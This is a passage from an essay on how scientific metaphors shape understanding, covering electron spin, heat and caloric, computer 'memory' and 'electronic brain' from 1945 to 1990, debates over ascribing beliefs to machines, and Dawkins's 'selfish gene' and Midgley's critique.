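In *The Mystery of Spin*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects to Sebens's project itself. Physicists define angular momentum by what rotations do to a system. Rotating a wave moves its values to new places, and this gives orbital angular momentum, the ordinary kind. If the values themselves also change, as an arrow changes direction when it is turned, the calculation produces a second term, which is spin. Woit writes that spin "has nothing to do with stuff moving in space". He compares Sebens's project to disliking potential energy and trying to reinterpret all of it as motion.

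In Scientific American's *Quantum Particles Aren't Spinning. So Where Does Their Spin Come From?*, the physicist Mark Srednicki calls it a matter of "choice or definition or taste" whether to say that the electron really spins. The physicist Sean Carroll thinks Sebens is on the right track but expects colleagues to ask what they would gain. The argument continued in December 2025, when Sebens published *Towards a Better Understanding of the Electron's Magnetic Moment* in reply to a critic, Sanchioni, who had warned that mechanical pictures could send students looking for mechanisms where none are needed. Sebens answered that a theory which predicts without describing what exists gives an incomplete explanation.

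The word "spin" describes the field almost literally if Sebens is right, but it is a metaphor if Woit is right. Physicists can leave the question open and still agree about every measurement described above, because Sebens reinterprets the existing equations without changing them.

### What students picture

Teachers in the Como school district in Italy asked pupils to define some terms from quantum physics before studying the subject. The pupils typically defined spin as the direction in which the electron rotates. According to *Bringing the second quantum revolution into high school* (2022), they mostly meant the electron's motion around the atom, and only one definition mentioned rotation about the electron's own axis. Their textbooks had stressed that spin has nothing to do with the electron's motion, but the pupils seem to have remembered only the word.

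Older students make similar mistakes. *Insights into teaching quantum mechanics in secondary and lower undergraduate education* (2017), a review, cites three groups of researchers who found that many students thought spin was a real rotation. One of them, Özcan, noticed that these students often also pictured the atom classically, while students who described spin correctly more often used the quantum model. This makes it less clear that the word "spin" is to blame, because students who already imagine electrons as little planets have a reason to think they rotate, whatever the property is called.

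In *Student understanding of quantum mechanics at the beginning of graduate instruction* (2016), a beam of electrons that are all "up" along *z* passes through a magnetic field that varies along *x*, and students had to sketch the pattern on a distant screen. The beam splits into two spots, because "up" along *z* is an equal mixture of "up" and "down" along *x*. Only 23% answered correctly. The most common difficulty was thinking that a field at right angles to the spin could not split the beam.

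Those students' explanations don't show that they were picturing a tiny top or bar magnet, although either would behave just as they expected. One student wrote that the field was perpendicular to "the wavefunction", and another, in an interview, could not remember what a plot of the spin state looked like. The researchers attributed such answers to the abstract nature of spin. Unlike the Como pupils, who had the wrong picture, these students may have had too little of one.

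Teachers get contradictory advice about this. *Teaching the EPR-Paradox at High School?* recommends giving no image of spin and starting from the Stern–Gerlach experiment. Adams, Lonshakova and colleagues (2024), in *Spin(ing) into the classroom*, use tops and gyroscopes to introduce quantum spin to pupils in Years 6 to 10, because the toys also have angular momentum. The pupils said they enjoyed the lessons, but this doesn't show whether they came to believe that an electron is a small top.

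Even one textbook author can give both kinds of advice. *The Pilot-Wave Perspective on Spin* (2013) quotes David Griffiths's electrodynamics textbook, where he invites readers to picture the electron, "if you wish, as a tiny spinning sphere of charge". His quantum mechanics textbook has an exercise in which students work out that the surface of such a sphere would have to move faster than light.

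### Heat, the fluid that stayed in the grammar

People do ask what is spinning in electron spin, but hardly anyone asks what "heat" is a metaphor for. In the late eighteenth century many chemists believed that heat was an invisible fluid, *caloric*, which flowed from hot things into cold ones. Physicists abandoned this idea in the nineteenth century, but they still say that heat flows, that a body loses heat and that a material has a heat capacity.

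In physics, *heat* is now energy that passes from one thing to another because of a difference in temperature. It is the name of a transfer, and the transfer is over once the temperatures are equal. Energy can also enter a body through *work*, such as stirring or squeezing. If *Q* is the heat that goes in and *W* is the work done on the body, its internal energy changes by

Δ*U* = *Q* + *W*

Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,200 joules. A stove supplies all of that energy as heat (*Q*), while a paddle wheel in an insulated tank supplies it all as work (*W*). The water ends up in the same state either way, so examining it can't show how much heat went in. The water therefore doesn't contain a definite amount of heat, as it would if heat were a fluid.

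The picture of heat as a fluid survives partly because it often works. If a kilogram of water at 80 °C is mixed with a kilogram at 20 °C in an insulated jug, the hot water loses as much heat as the cold water gains, and both end up at about 50 °C. Caloric theory gives the same answer. It differs from the modern account when work is involved, as when a bicycle pump gets hot because someone has squeezed the air inside it. The picture of the electron as a spinning ball fails on the first calculation anyone tries, but a student can do many mixing exercises without finding out that heat is not a substance.

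The *Resource Letter TTSM-1* (2014), a guide to the literature on teaching thermodynamics, describes a long-running argument over whether "heat" should be a noun or a verb, and whether the choice affects what students understand. It also lists a study by R. Lancor, who found six metaphors in science textbooks that treat energy as a substance, including one in which it flows and another in which it is stored. Teachers who replace "heat" with "energy" may therefore still give students the idea of a fluid.

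Brookes and Etkina (2007), in *Using conceptual metaphor and functional grammar*, propose that such wording could mislead students because they take physicists' metaphors further than physicists intend and use the grammar of a sentence to decide what kind of thing it is about. A noun used with verbs like "flow" and "fill" would then sound like the name of a substance. Brookes and Etkina developed this proposal from the way people talk about quantum mechanics, so for heat it is only a prediction, and the dispute about nouns and verbs is still open.

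### Both words under the three tests

"Spin" and "heat" both pass the definition test. Uncharged particles such as the neutron also have spin, which the University of Maryland counts among the odder facts about it. But the definition in terms of rotations applies to the neutron without requiring a charge that turns. Likewise, by the definition of heat, the paddle wheel does not heat the water, even though the water gets hotter.

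The replacement test gives different results for "spin" depending on the date. If "K1" replaces "spin" in today's theory, the leaning electron still has a 75% chance of being "up". Uhlenbeck's 1925 argument fails the test, because it drew the electron's angular momentum and magnetism from the picture of a rotating electron, and neither follows from a fourth quantum number called K1. Even so, the argument led to a discovery. A metaphor can be most useful while it still fails this test, provided that somebody later finds equations that don't need it.

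"Heat" already has a meaningless label, *Q*, and every calculation works with it. But people reasoning in words often wrongly conclude that if water got hotter, heat must have gone in. The equation Δ*U* = *Q* + *W* makes this mistake easier to avoid because it includes work, *W*, which can also raise the water's internal energy.

The inference test gives different results for specialists and students. Physicists who disagree about whether anything turns still predict the same two spots on the screen. The Como pupils concluded that the electron goes round, as the ordinary sense of "spin" suggests, although their textbooks denied it. The planetary picture of the atom probably contributed to the mistake, but only a comparison between classes taught with different words would show how much. For "heat", the false conclusion is that a hot body contains a quantity of it, which everyday talk of keeping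 the heat in also supports. But a student who makes this mistake is less likely to be corrected, because "heat" doesn't sound like a metaphor and the calculations usually come out right.

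## Memory, electronic brains and thinking machines, 1945 to 1990

Few people who buy a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory think of a mind remembering things, just as few think of a fluid when they hear "heat". Computer designers borrowed the word "memory" from human memory in the 1940s, when people were applying many other human words to the new machines. "Computer" itself had been the name of a job. "Memory" became an ordinary technical term, while "electronic brain" was in headlines for years and then largely disappeared. By the 1970s AI researchers were naming parts of their programs after understanding and goals, and some of their colleagues objected.

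### The part that holds the numbers

In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann drafted the design of EDVAC, a computer that would hold its instructions electronically alongside its numbers, in a part he called the memory. He wrote of the machine's "organs", and compared its memory, arithmetic and control parts to the neurons that link the brain's inputs to its outputs. A year later, *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, still listed "organs" for arithmetic, "memory-storage", control and contact with the human operator.

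British engineers generally said "store", as Charles Babbage had in the nineteenth century when he planned a mechanical computer. Cambridge University's machine of 1949 was called the Electronic Delay Storage Automatic Calculator, or EDSAC. Von Neumann often just wrote "M". The difference in vocabulary amounts to an unplanned replacement test, because engineers on both sides of the Atlantic built the same kind of machine, and no calculation depended on whether they called this part a memory or a store.

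"Memory" also passes the definition test. The part has to store a number and return it unchanged when the program calls for it. If the number comes back altered, the memory is faulty, and nobody needs to consider how human memories change with each retelling.

Even people who disliked comparing machines with brains used the word "memory". In the *Spectator* column *Marginal Comment*, Nicolson (1949) wrote that EDSAC "possesses a memory, in the shape of facts packed tight", but that it was not a mechanical brain and could not think. According to Time's January 1950 cover story, *The Thinking Machine*, some computer builders deplored the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch's brain analogies but agreed with him that the machines needed better memories.

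### The job that became a machine

Until the 1940s a computer was usually a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, many thousands of human computers worked in business, government and research, doing calculations by fixed rules. During the Second World War the US Army trained about 100 of them, mostly women with college degrees, to work out firing tables for guns. According to C. Dianne Martin's *ENIAC* (1995), even a basic table needed two to four thousand trajectories for each pairing of gun and shell, and a single trajectory could take a human computer three days. ENIAC, the electronic machine that the Army paid for, took 20 seconds to calculate the trajectory of a shell that flew for 30 seconds.

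People called a device that did the clerks' calculations a "computing machine". In the late 1940s and early 1950s they shortened this to "computer", at first usually with "electronic" or "digital" in front. The word hardly counts as a metaphor, because the machine followed rules to get a number, as the clerks had.

The word "computer" did carry connotations from the human job that did not fit the machine. A clerk whose sums made a bridge 458,763 miles too long would suspect a mistake, but Nicolson joked that a trustful engineer with a faulty machine might build it. The clerks' jobs then disappeared, and so did the ordinary sense of the word. Someone who has never heard of human computers can't draw conclusions about the machine from what they were like. In Black's terms, the old comparison is extinct, like the comparison to a little mouse in "muscle". "Memory" and "brain" can't become extinct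 in this way, because people go on having memories and brains.

### Hartree and the headlines

The US War Department showed ENIAC to reporters in February 1946. The next day's headlines included "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein" and "It Won't Mind the Baby - Yet". Martin analysed the nouns, adjectives and verbs that journalists applied to the machine in the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the recurring attributes were fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious.

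The builders tried to correct this. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, told the *Baltimore Sun* that the machine relieved scientists of long calculations but did not replace original thinking. When an algebra student wrote to ask about doing a problem on a computer, Mauchly answered that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic". His correction still implies that the machine knows how to do arithmetic. He apparently did not notice that he had used "know", a word researchers now apply to language models.

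The British physicist Douglas Hartree had tested ENIAC and described it soberly in *Nature* in October 1946. The London *Times* followed with an article headed "An Electronic Brain: Solving Abstruse Problems; Valves with a Memory". Hartree wrote to the editor at once, arguing that such machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" (quoted in Gonçalves, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, 2024). The *Times* printed his letter on 7 November under a heading that called "electronic brain" a misleading term but did not mention "valves with a memory".

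The comparison Hartree objected to came from officials and scientists as well as newspapers. A few days earlier, Lord Mountbatten, an admiral and radio specialist, had told a dinner of radio engineers about an "electronic brain" and machines that would exercise choice and judgment, as the New Zealand newspaper *Press* reported in *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946). A British government department announced a planned computer as "a New Automatic Brain". Its designer, the mathematician Alan Turing, said he was "building a brain". Howard Aiken of Harvard, who built computers, took Hartree's side, telling The Saturday Evening Post in *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) that they "can't think any more than a stone".

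Martin argues that the headlines shaped public belief for decades. Her article draws on her 1993 study, *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine*, and cites attitude surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991. In all four, a significant number of people still saw computers as "awesome thinking machines", agreeing, for example, that computers can think like a human being or that there is no limit to what they can do. Martin points out that the press had been printing the same images.

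The resemblance is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the headlines caused the beliefs. Martin doesn't compare people who had read such headlines with people who hadn't. Her articles came from papers collected for a lawsuit, and she assumed that they were representative. Films also spread similar ideas. An article from Penn State recalls *Desk Set* (1957), in which a computer fires a television network's whole research staff, the head of the network, and the engineer who installed it. Hearing that a machine had done a hundred years of mathematics in two hours could also have been enough to convince people that it thinks. For the inference test, the surveys establish that many people held the false belief, but not how much the word "brain" contributed to it.

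### Why "memory" stayed and "electronic brain" went

*The Electronic B.R.A.I.N*, an essay on computers in film and television, links the change of image to the personal computer. Films of the mainframe era showed computers as rivals to human intelligence, but people came to see the personal computer as an extension of their own abilities. Familiarity may have helped, as Darwin hoped it would with "natural selection", because it is hard to stay in awe of a machine you use to type letters. But people grew just as familiar with computer memory and still call it "memory".

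The difference lies partly in how much each word implies. "Memory" names one part with one job, and engineers could say exactly when the part was doing it. A brain does many things, including feeling, moving a body and deciding what to do next, and people had not agreed which of these a machine must do to count as a brain. To argue about whether ENIAC was a brain, they had to ask what real brains do, so "electronic brain" fails the definition test. The same retreat from "brain" to "memory" occurs in the comedy *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961). A scientist calls a naval computer an "electronic brain" and talks about its "cortex", but when asked whether it can think, he gives a qualified no and praises its "superhuman memory" instead.

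Engineers also needed a word for the part that holds the numbers, because they often had to refer to it. They already called the whole machine a "computer", which implied only calculation, so they didn't need "electronic brain". This explanation fits all three terms, but three cases are too few to test it.

### Turing's forecast about words

In a 1950 paper, Turing predicted that people who objected to talk of thinking machines would lose the argument by the end of the century. He proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with an imitation game. In its best-known form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with storage for about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator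 would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

Two sentences later, he also predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

The prediction about the game concerns what machines can do, but this one also concerns what people will say and what their listeners will accept. Gonçalves thinks it restates the game prediction in everyday language. On this reading, the 70% figure was a rough way to describe a culture where talk of thinking machines has become ordinary.

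Ordinary usage at the time certainly did not support Turing. The philosopher Wolfe Mays, who had taken part in a seminar with Turing in Manchester, cited a dictionary against him in *Can Machines Think*. It contrasted a machine with a being that has "life, consciousness and will". Mays also observed that we usually keep the word "thinking" for human beings. He would have been right about usage even if a machine had already won the imitation game.

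A change in the meanings of words would not answer Hartree's objection as easily. In 1949 he strengthened it by citing Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Babbage's planned machine had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing replied that computers could learn, and asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown out of something they had been taught.

Turing's forecast has the same weakness as Darwin's, because people may stop objecting for more than one reason. Nobody argued when somebody waiting for a slow computer in 2000 said "it's thinking", even though nobody had changed their mind about machines. People can also believe in thinking machines too early. In Martin's surveys, some of those questioned in 1963 already agreed that computers think like human beings, though the computers of the day did not.

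### McDermott's renaming on a small program

The idea behind "electronic brain" outlived the phrase. In *The Computational Metaphor and Artificial Intelligence*, West and Travis (1991) borrow the philosopher Earl MacCormac's distinction between metaphors that people come to take literally because research keeps confirming the likeness and those they take literally merely because they have heard them so often. West and Travis worry about the second kind, because researchers who assume that a computer is a kind of mind readily accept, without examining either claim, that computing is a kind of thinking and that matching patterns is a kind of seeing.

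McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, found the same habit in programs and proposed the renaming from which the replacement test derives. He objected to what he called wishful mnemonics, names that describe, as the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's put it, what you would like the program to do. He accepted descriptive names in ordinary programming, where a programmer who calls a procedure SORT knows what sorting is and can check whether the list comes out in order.

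The following program answers questions of the form "Is an X a Y?":

```
KNOWLEDGE:   canary → bird    bird → animal    oak → tree

UNDERSTAND (X, Y):
   1. If X is the same word as Y, print "Yes" and stop.
   2. If no arrow leads from X, print "No" and stop.
   3. Replace X with the word its arrow points to.
      Go back to step 1.
```

For "Is a canary an animal?", the program starts at "canary", follows the arrows to "bird" and then to "animal", and prints "Yes". For "Is a canary a pet?", it follows the same arrows to "animal", where they end, and prints "No". These names make it tempting to say that the program understood both questions, consulted its knowledge and decided that a canary is not a pet.

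Here is the same program with McDermott's kind of label:

```
G0035:   A → B    B → C    D → E

G0034 (X, Y):
   1. If X is the same symbol as Y, print G0036 and stop.
   2. If no arrow leads from X, print G0037 and stop.
   3. Replace X with the symbol its arrow points to.
      Go back to step 1.
```

If you replace the English names in a program about canaries with arbitrary symbols, the program does exactly what it did before, but there is no longer any reason to think that it understands canaries. McDermott did this to a program that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind, replacing "state of mind" with G1073. *Truly Part of You* quotes him as saying that the result, IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), "looks much more dubious".

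Renaming also uncovers a mistake. The program prints G0037 whenever it runs out of arrows. The programmer had translated G0037 as "No", but "No chain found" would be accurate, because running out of arrows isn't evidence that canaries are not pets.

An honest name for the procedure would be FOLLOW-ARROWS, because it follows arrows on every run. McDermott himself suggested NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER for a program of this general kind. If the programmer's theory is that finding intersections in a network amounts to understanding, this name lets others see the theory and dispute it. A name may also claim a purpose if somebody can check the claim. ANSWER-CATEGORY-QUESTIONS would be fair if the programmer reported which questions the program was given and how many it got right. UNDERSTAND would need an agreed test of understanding, and the name would then add nothing to the evidence from the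 test results.

But renaming defeats only an argument that depended on the name. It cannot show that a program lacks understanding, because somebody could label every cell in a human brain G0001, G0002 and so on, and understanding would not appear in that description either.

### Beliefs for thermostats

In 1979 John McCarthy, who had helped to organise the 1956 conference at which AI became a field, defended the use of mental words for machines. West and Travis quote his rule that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us to understand, predict or repair the machine. If a printer stops because a sensor has stuck, a technician who is told that the printer "thinks" the tray is empty will check the sensor instead of fetching paper.

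McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs even to thermostats. In his account, a thermostat could believe that the room was too cold, too hot or all right, but had no beliefs about matters such as who won the battle of Waterloo. He granted that we can understand a thermostat perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to it, and used it as an example because everyone knows how it works. He thought mental words were most useful for systems whose workings we know only in part.

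The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already described a general method of this kind, which he called the *intentional stance*. We treat a system as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what is rational given them. Dennett's usual example was a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but would never finish in time. Assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules is much quicker, because it excludes most of the legal moves.

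One worry is that this would let us ascribe beliefs to anything. Dennett considered the theory that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The theory correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we knew that already, so we have no reason to adopt it.

The intentional stance necessarily fails the replacement test, because its predictions come from what we know about people who want things. If a chess computer "G0034s" to win instead of "wants" to win, an opponent can't use that description to predict its moves. The thermostat's "belief" that the room is too cold passes, since "state 1" would do just as well, but that also means the word "belief" adds little. Mental words are most useful when they bring in connotations, and somebody then has to check which of those connotations hold. The same question arises for today's AI agents, which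 people describe as wanting things.

The philosopher John Searle objected that useful predictions do not give a machine a mind. In 1980 he imagined a person who knows no Chinese, in a room with English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back sensible answers in Chinese, though the person inside understands none of it. A computer running a program only matches symbols too, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the person does not. Searle answered that the person could memorise the instructions and leave the room, and would still not understand Chinese.

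Searle later distinguished real mental states from "as-if" ones. A thirsty gardener has a real mental state. If the gardener says that the lawn is thirsty, everybody understands that it needs water, but the grass only behaves *as if* it were thirsty. Searle held that thermostats and computers likewise have only "as-if" beliefs.

Dennett and Searle could watch the same chess program, predict the same moves and still disagree about whether it wants to win. Dennett held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs, for people as well as machines. Searle held that whether something has beliefs is a further fact, which depends on what brains do. They disagreed about how to define belief, and an agreed definition would settle the matter. By contrast, physicists who argue about whether an electron really turns share a mathematical definition of spin.

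The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, quoted by West and Travis, wanted researchers to treat computation as a literal account of thinking, not just a figure of speech. He argued that theorists who speak literally have to accept the consequences of what they say, while those who speak only metaphorically can always appeal to some unspecified likeness. West and Travis accept part of this argument, but reply that it is a poor reason to take a metaphor literally when only repetition has made the metaphor seem true.

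### Dijkstra's fines

In a 1988 essay on teaching, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra urged departments never to let students describe programs or equipment in human terms. He suggested fines of a quarter for undergraduates, two quarters for graduate students and five dollars for faculty. He blamed von Neumann for starting the habit, and wrote that he had seen programs described as wanting, knowing, expecting and believing things, each time causing avoidable confusion.

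A programmer who says that a procedure "knows" the list is in order may not ask which earlier step put it in order. The missing step is easier to notice if the programmer has to write "the list is in order when this step begins". Dijkstra thought that programmers should prove their programs correct, which requires statements like the second one. But his evidence was his own experience, not a comparison between classes. His rule would also forbid the remark about the printer, even though that remark helps the technician look in the right place.

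*The brain is a computer is a brain* (Baria and Cross, 2021) quotes another complaint that Dijkstra made in 1985. People who talk about machines in human terms, he wrote, also begin to talk about people in mechanical terms. He thought that articles on computer-assisted learning reduced education to something like training Pavlov's dog. MacCormac had made a similar point about "belief". If people and computers both have beliefs, someone may conclude that a human belief is only a tendency to act, because a computer's belief is only that.

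Baria and Cross give everyday examples, such as people who can't "process" all that information or don't have the "bandwidth" for something. They also list "tons of memory" among the phrases about computers that are now so ordinary that they can easily seem literal. If "memory" does mislead anyone now, it may well mislead them about people. Computer memory gives back exactly what went in, and a juror who thinks human memory does the same will trust a confident witness too much.

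## Selfish genes: the definition, the dispute and the readers

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins applied "selfish", a word for a human vice, to pieces of DNA and defined it without reference to motives. The philosopher Mary Midgley attacked the book in *Gene-juggling* (1979), partly because she thought it would persuade readers that people are selfish too. Those readers would be carrying the word back from genes to people, as a juror does with "memory" when he expects human memory to work like a computer's. Midgley badly misread Dawkins's definition, but she had a point about the readers, and Dawkins himself made the mistake she feared they would make.

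### The gene's-eye view

Dawkins wanted to explain why animals help one another, even when helping does them great harm. Biologists had often answered that animals do this for the good of the species. But an animal that accepts help and gives none usually leaves more offspring than its helpful neighbours, so helpfulness should dwindle within a group even if the group would be better off with it.

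Dawkins's alternative, the *gene's-eye view*, is to ask which genes end up with the most copies in later generations. *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (Dawkins, 1981) applies it to maternal care. Genes that make mothers look after their young tend to survive in those young, while genes that make mothers neglect their young tend to end up in dead infants. After enough generations, most mothers carry genes for care, and this doesn't require the genes or the mothers to plan anything.

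Dawkins defines an entity as *altruistic* if its behaviour increases another's welfare at the expense of its own, and *selfish* if its behaviour has the opposite effect. He defines "welfare" as chances of survival. Only effects count, so an oak that grew fewer leaves than it could use, leaving some light for the saplings around it, would be altruistic, even though Dawkins assumes that oaks have no emotions and can't calculate. A selfish gene is one whose effects improve its own chances of surviving, as copies, at the expense of its *alleles*, the alternative versions that can occupy the same place on a chromosome.

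"A gene for care" is also shorthand. Midgley thought Dawkins's argument required all behaviour to divide into units, each governed by a single gene. Dawkins answered that when geneticists speak of a gene "for" something, they only ever mean a difference between individuals. If one allele caused a brain defect that stopped its carriers from learning to read, the ordinary allele would count as a gene "for reading", although no single gene could build that ability. Likewise, changing one word of a recipe may change the whole cake, even though no crumb corresponds to that word.

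### A selfish gene in an unselfish animal

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives will spread. *Hamilton's rule* is that it spreads if

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up and *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result. The relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the relative shares a rare allele the helper carries, which is 1/2 for full siblings.

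Suppose an allele makes a bird give up one chick of its own to help its sister raise three more. Then *rb* is 1/2 × 3, or 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1, so the allele spreads. Counting copies gives the same answer. The lost chick would have had a 1/2 chance of inheriting the allele, so losing it removes half a copy on average. The sister has a 1/2 chance of carrying the allele and, if she does, a 1/2 chance of passing it to each chick, so each extra chick has a 1/4 chance of inheriting it. The three chicks together add three-quarters of a copy on average, for a net gain of a quarter of a copy.

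Helping its sister makes the bird altruistic, because it has fewer chicks than it could have had. (Dawkins's definition mentions only survival, but biologists usually count offspring as well.) The same act makes the allele selfish, because it becomes more common at the expense of the allele that lets birds ignore their sisters. If the bird helped a half-sister instead, *r* would be 1/4 and *rb* only 0.75, so the allele would decline.

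Brown (2026), in *Not selfish — and not really genes*, a reassessment of the book at fifty, gives the more drastic example of a worker bee that stings an intruder and dies, while the queen lives on to lay more eggs that share the gene for stinging. So a selfish gene can produce an unselfish animal, even one that dies for its relatives.

### Selfish genetic elements

In this sense, nearly every gene that natural selection has made common is selfish, including genes that help build eyes. Brown finds a still broader sense in Dawkins, in which a thing is selfish if it has a distinct identity that selection can act on. Brown thinks a new name for this idea might have prevented a lot of confusion.

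Meanwhile, geneticists needed a name for a less common kind of DNA, which spreads without helping the organism that carries it and sometimes harms it. They called it selfish DNA, parasitic DNA, ultra-selfish genes or genomic outlaws. According to the review *Selfish genetic elements*, John Werren and colleagues ended the confusion in 1988 by coining and formally defining the term *selfish genetic element*.

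Some of these elements spread by *drive*. Normally, a parent with one copy of an allele passes it to half of its offspring. *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive* uses "drive" for any process by which a genetic element is passed on more often than that. The element may hinder the transmission of its competitors, for example, or make extra copies of itself.

Suppose that carriers of either sex pass an allele to 90% of their offspring. While the allele is rare, nearly every carrier has a single copy and mates with a non-carrier. In a population of constant size, an ordinary animal has two surviving offspring on average. If carrying the allele reduces this number by a fraction *s*, each carrier produces

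2 × 0.9 × (1 − *s*)

new carriers. The allele spreads if the result is more than 1, so *s* has to be less than 4/9, or about 44%.

| Reduction in carriers' offspring | New carriers per carrier | While the allele is rare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | Spreads quickly |
| 30% | 1.26 | Spreads about tenfold in ten generations |
| 44.4% | 1.0 | Stays at the same level |
| 50% | 0.9 | Declines |

An ordinary allele that reduced its carriers' number of offspring by 30% would soon disappear. If the drive worked in only one sex, carriers would pass the allele to 70% of offspring on average, and it could spread only if it reduced their number of offspring by less than about 29%.

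The birds' helping allele is selfish by Dawkins's definition, but it is not a selfish genetic element, because it goes to half of a carrier's chicks like an ordinary allele.

### Mackie, Midgley and Dawkins

Dawkins had also used imaginary birds to explain how favours between non-relatives could evolve. "Suckers" groom any bird that needs it, "cheats" accept grooming and never return it, and "grudgers" groom others but refuse any bird that has refused them before. In a 1978 article, "The Law of the Jungle", the philosopher J. L. Mackie applied this to human morals. Midgley quotes him as saying that "a grudger is rather like you and me" and that suckers endanger the grudgers. He thought this gave new support to Nietzsche's low opinion of Christian morality, since Christ had told people to return good for evil.

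Dawkins was more interested in what the article implied about birds. In the model, either cheats or grudgers take over a population once they pass a critical share of it, so some groups would end up as cheats and others as grudgers. If groups of cheats then died out more often, selection between groups might work after all. This suggestion doesn't depend on the everyday meanings of "cheat" and "grudger".

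Midgley replied to Mackie and Dawkins together. Genes cannot be selfish, she wrote, "any more than atoms can be jealous, elephants abstract or biscuits teleological". She thought Dawkins's central claim was that human emotions are entirely self-interested, and that he based it on the emotions of genes. She was plainly wrong, because Dawkins had attributed no emotions to genes and had expressly set aside the psychology of motives when he defined "selfish". Several of her objections are therefore true but irrelevant. For example, she pointed out that parents care for young who will never repay them, but Dawkins had written much more about parental care than about repayment.

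In his reply, Dawkins denied that "selfish" was a metaphor as biologists use it. He argued that a philosopher may dislike a biologist's definition, but may not substitute another and then call the biologist's statement nonsense. He asked why Midgley had not also told physicists that fundamental particles cannot have charm, which is the name of a property of certain quarks. *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins*, an article about his critics, calls Midgley perhaps the most notorious of his critics in the humanities.

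But part of her article still stands despite the mistake. Midgley argued that scientists who turn a metaphor into a model have to prune it, as biologists who write about a "mechanism" in the body have dropped the suggestion that somebody invented it. Everyone agrees that conscious motives have to be removed from "selfish genes". Without them, she argued, nothing in the metaphor justifies moving from "genes are selfish" to "people are selfish".

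Dawkins insisted that he had not made that move. He disapproved of egoism and doubted that people are fundamentally selfish. Midgley had accused him of calling people Chicago gangsters, when in fact he had compared gangsters with genes. He argued that both have survived in a highly competitive world, and that we can infer something about their qualities from this. He protested that a man who had risen to the top of the Church of England would have served just as well. This is not quite convincing, because he went on to expect "ruthless selfishness" in genes, and an archbishop would have been an odd example to introduce that quality. Midgley preferred to compare genes to travellers who have each crossed a terrible desert. We can infer that the travellers are strong, but even if they used up supplies that would have saved others, we learn nothing about their characters unless they knew what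 they were doing.

By 1983, when Midgley published *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, she had apologised for losing her temper and accepted that biologists do use "selfish" in Dawkins's sense. She now asked why they had chosen it over "self-preserving", "self-replicating" or "competitive". She argued that occasionally repeating a definition is not enough to overcome everyday usage, and that writers should also avoid emotive phrases and keep the word out of the title. Dawkins had written of "ruthless selfishness" on page 2 of *The Selfish Gene*, before defining selfishness on page 4.

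She also had a good answer about charm, which physicists can safely attribute to a quark because the everyday meaning makes no sense there. Many sentences about selfishness make sense in both meanings, and in the everyday one they sound like a familiar, cynical view of human nature. Midgley thought confusion was unavoidable when biologists applied the word to people, because it was then back on its "home ground".

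Dawkins had come close to the same point two years earlier. He noted that if he wrote about a "selfish elephant", he would have to state repeatedly whether he meant its feelings or its behaviour, since elephants may well feel something like human selfishness. He thought he was safe with genes because no sensible person credits them with feelings. But his book also discusses people, and the phrase "selfish people" needs at least as much clarification as "selfish elephant".

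Midgley also complained that the word hid the theory's most encouraging result. *Kin selection*, the process that Hamilton's rule describes, explains how creatures that care for others can evolve. This counts against the old doctrine that everyone acts only for their own advantage, yet biologists were describing kin selection in the language of that doctrine.

### "We are born selfish"

The best evidence for Midgley's worry is a sentence on page 3 of *The Selfish Gene*: "Let us try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish."

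The second half of that sentence does not follow from the theory in either sense of "selfish". In the ordinary sense, it is a claim about human motives, which Dawkins said the book was not about. In the technical sense, it would mean that people are born to behave in ways that help them survive at others' expense. But selfish genes can also produce the opposite behaviour, as in the bird that helps its sister.

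Dawkins came to agree. In his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition (2006), he called "born selfish" misleading and asked readers to mentally delete that "rogue sentence" and others like it. He explained that he had begun to think clearly only in 1978 about the difference between *replicators*, which in practice are genes, and *vehicles*, the bodies that carry them. He also advised readers to stress "gene" rather than "selfish" in the title. The fiftieth-anniversary edition (Oxford University Press, 2026) reprints the introduction.

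The slip is also evidence that specialists can make this mistake. Dawkins knew the definition as well as anyone could, but he still wrote a sentence that depends on the meaning he was about to exclude.

### When it helps to treat genes as agents

Biologists still write about genes as if they had interests. *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict*, a 2025 research paper, opens with a remark by the US secretary of state in 1962 about being "eyeball to eyeball" with an opponent. It then describes the genes an animal inherits from its mother and those from its father as rivals that can "disagree".

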